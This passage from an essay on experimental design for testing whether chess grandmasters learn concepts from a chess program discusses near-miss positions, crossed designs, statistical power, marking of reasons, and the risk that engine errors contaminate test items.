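The remembered move also has to stay tempting. Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, gave 17 experts positions that resembled familiar checkmates. Eight experts chose the familiar move when it was good but not the best, and none chose it when it was a blunder. An expert can reject an obvious blunder by calculating for a moment, so a near-miss built around one would reveal little about what the expert had learned.

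Some near-misses will be too hard. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet checked for this in *Inflexibility of Experts*. They asked players for the shortest win in a position with a well-known checkmate in five moves and a less familiar one in three. All the grandmasters found the shorter mate, but only 50% of International Masters, 18% of Masters and no Candidate Masters did. When the researchers moved one bishop so that the familiar mate no longer worked, everyone who had missed the shorter mate found it.

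Each time an expert fails a near-miss, a tester could likewise present a version that rules out the remembered move. If the expert then finds the right answer, remembering that move had probably kept them from finding it before.

Thibaut and Gelaes show how much the results depend on the choice of items. In the earlier animal experiments, the easiest animals, whose three features all pointed to the same category, were never near-misses. When they controlled for such differences, near-misses were no longer harder than lookalikes. The effect returned when they made the new animals look more like the studied ones. Before a chess experiment, other strong players should therefore rate how similar the positions look and try to solve them without teaching.

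### Measuring solution geometry

A tester can map the solution geometry around a position by repeating these steps for many features. If the program's choice flips in six of 40 plausible single changes, those six show which differences matter there. Testing the 780 possible pairs of changes can also show when one feature matters only in the presence of another. For example, moving Black's pawn might change the best move only while White still has a queen.

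The tester can then measure how well the expert's choices follow the map:

sensitivity = share of near-misses where the expert drops the remembered move − share of lookalikes where the expert drops it.

A player with only exact recall guesses in both near-misses and lookalikes and drops the remembered move 80% of the time, so the sensitivity is 80 − 80 = 0. A player who recalls by resemblance drops it about 10% of the time in both, which also gives 0. A player who understands the principle drops it in 15% of lookalikes and at least 85% of near-misses, which gives a sensitivity of at least 70 points.

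Disguised positions are harder to build because someone has to decide that two different-looking positions follow the same principle. One way to check that judgement is to make the corresponding change in both. If moving the pawn in front of Black's king flips the choice in the studied position, a similar change should flip it in the disguised one. The best first move should also be different, so that the expert can't repeat it. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), a study of people solving puzzles with and without AI help, the later puzzles shared strategic ideas with the earlier ones but had different best first moves.

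### Teaching each expert half the concepts

The grandmaster study had no untaught group. A *crossed design* provides a comparison even when experts are scarce, by teaching each expert half of the concepts and testing that expert on all of them. Each expert's results on the taught half are compared with their own results on the untaught half.

Suppose there are eight concepts, each with three positions of every kind. Testing all 96 positions at five minutes each takes eight hours, spread over several days. In each pair of experts, one studies 12 positions, three for each of four randomly chosen concepts, and the other studies 12 positions for the remaining four concepts. The table shows how many of the 24 near-misses and disguised positions each expert in one pair solves.

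| | Concepts 1–4 | Concepts 5–8 | Difference between taught and untaught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 19 (taught) | 9 (untaught) | 10 |
| Expert B | 12 (untaught) | 18 (taught) | 6 |

Expert A's lead of 10 may partly reflect easier positions for concepts 1–4. If so, those easier positions also reduced Expert B's lead. Averaging the two leads cancels this difference in difficulty and gives an estimated benefit from teaching of (10 + 6)/2 = 8 positions, or 33 percentage points.

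Medical researchers use a similar method in *crossover trials*, where each patient receives both treatments in random order. According to *Design, Analysis, and Reporting of Crossover Trials for Inclusion in a Meta-Analysis*, such a trial can in theory match the precision of an ordinary two-group trial with half as many people, or fewer. Its main weakness is *carryover*, in which the effects of one treatment last into the next treatment period. Experts can't unlearn a concept, so the proposed design compares taught concepts with untaught ones instead of switching the teaching on and off. But learning one concept may still help with another, which would raise the score on the untaught half and make the teaching look less effective than it was.

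Choosing the taught concepts at random also lets researchers test a single expert's result. Suppose Expert A solves 6, 5, 5 and 3 of the six positions for each taught concept, and 4, 2, 2 and 1 for the untaught ones. There are 70 ways to choose four concepts out of eight, and only two give the taught concepts a total of 19 or more. If teaching made no difference, a result this good would come up about 3% of the time. *Power of a randomization test* stresses that this reasoning works only if the researchers list the possible assignments in advance and draw one at random. A pair of experts still has only 70 possible assignments, because Expert A's concepts determine Expert B's, but three pairs have 343,000.

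Researchers disagree about how much they can learn from a few participants. *Small is beautiful* (Smith and Little, 2018) defends experiments that test a few people many times and treat each person as a replication of the whole experiment. *Bioacoustic Field Research*, a guide to experiments on primate calls, warns that testing one animal 20 times with each of two calls still gives a sample of one.

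Both are right, but about different claims. Testing this grandmaster on many positions can show that he or she learned these concepts, which is the kind of evidence needed to prove that people can learn a machine's strategy at all. To estimate how many grandmasters could learn it, researchers need to test more of them.

Testing a few more experts also makes a modest benefit much easier to detect. Suppose teaching raises an expert's true success rate from 35% to 60%. With 24 taught and 24 untaught positions per expert, a simple significance test would detect this about 43% of the time with one expert and about 95% of the time with four who benefit equally. The real figures would be somewhat lower, because positions based on the same concept are not independent. *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?* adds that very small studies that do find an effect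 usually exaggerate its size.

### Random positions and a later test

Experts may improve just from studying any of the program's surprising moves. Another group should therefore study 12 strong moves from random positions, with the same analysis and study time, and then take the same test. If this group solved 45% of the near-misses and disguised positions, while experts solved 75% of those for the concepts they had studied, the concepts probably made the difference. If this group also reached 75%, there would be no reason to credit the concepts.

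With only four grandmasters available, it would be better to put all four in the crossed design. Researchers could first run the whole experiment, including the random group, on masters, who are much easier to recruit.

All the experts should return after about four months for a second test, which should repeat the studied positions but use new ones of the other three kinds. *Transfer in Learning New Vocabulary* describes studies in which people learned the populations of some countries and then estimated those of many others. Four months later, they had become less accurate about the countries they had studied, but not about the rest. An expert who has internalised a concept might similarly forget some studied positions and still solve new near-misses.

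Nobody can stop a grandmaster from using a chess program for four months. But that use should affect taught and untaught concepts about equally, so comparing them is still useful.

After the second test, the experts can learn the remaining concepts and take a third test, which gives each expert another chance to show a benefit. *The Single-Case Reporting Guideline In BEhavioural Interventions (SCRIBE) 2016 Statement* cites professional guidelines that call for an effect on at least three occasions. Promising to teach every expert all the concepts may also help recruitment. *Design issues in crossover trials involving patients with Parkinson's disease* reports that the chance of missing the active treatment deters many patients from joining ordinary trials.

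### Marking moves and reasons

As with endgame tables, the main score should depend on how much a move loses. For percentages like those in the table of three learners, a move could count as right if it lowers the chance of winning by less than one percentage point.

Experts should also write down their reason for each move before they learn whether it was right. The markers should see only the position, the move and the reason. They should not know who wrote the reason, which concepts that person had studied, or how well that person scored.

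Even good markers often disagree. Press and Golubev asked 15 titled players which of two explanations was better, without telling them which method had produced each. Pairs of players who judged the same question agreed 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. *Effects of the AMPPS One-on-One Mathematics Intervention* follows standards that call for checking markers' agreement on at least 20% of the results. For chess explanations, it would be safer to have two people mark every answer and to report these marks separately from the moves.

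### Objections to the design

Experts can memorise near-misses too. If each of 12 studied positions has 40 possible single changes, an expert could learn all 480 answers in one eight-hour day, at a minute each. Changing two features at once gives 9,360 positions, which would take almost 20 such days to learn. The tester should therefore include double changes and keep the test positions secret. An expert who memorises many examples and learns which differences to watch could still pass, but that expert would have learned what the answer depends on.

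A more serious problem is that the machine may be wrong, and searching for near-misses makes its errors more likely to enter the test. Suppose a tester tries 1,000 small changes to positions. In 50 of them the right move changes, and the program correctly changes its move each time. In another 10, the program changes its move when it should not. Its error rate is only 1%, yet 10 of the 60 apparent near-misses, or 17%, are mistakes. If a second program also gets the 50 real cases right but repeats only one of the errors, keeping only the positions on which both programs agree leaves 51 near-misses, of which one is a mistake.

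*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) distinguishes proper near-misses, which change the right answer, from *adversarial examples*, which change only the machine's answer. *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* (2022) found adversarial examples for Go programs, in which adding one meaningless stone to a position misled them. A long search by the same program may not correct such an error.

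Some checks can expose errors even when nobody knows the right evaluation. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) tested whether Leela Chess Zero's evaluation stayed the same when the board was mirrored or a player made a forced move. A tester could discard positions that fail such checks. However, *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) points out that left-right reflection puts the kings on squares from which they can't castle, so the two positions are strictly equivalent only if neither side could castle in the original. Endgame positions don't need these checks, because a database gives their exact results.

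An expert may also pass without being able to explain anything. Redington and Chater discuss experiments in which people study letter strings that follow hidden rules. They can then tell which new strings follow the rules, and do only slightly worse when the experimenters replace all the letters with different ones. Psychologists disagree about what this shows. A chess player with the same kind of skill would pass the proposed test, and should, because the player has internalised the strategy. A coach who wants to hire the player as a teacher should also look at the marks for reasons.

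Finally, an expert may grasp a sound principle that differs from the machine's, as the grandmaster in the bishop puzzle may have done. If teaching improved the expert's choices, the expert still learned something useful from the machine. To find out which principle the expert uses, a tester can add positions where the two principles lead to different moves.
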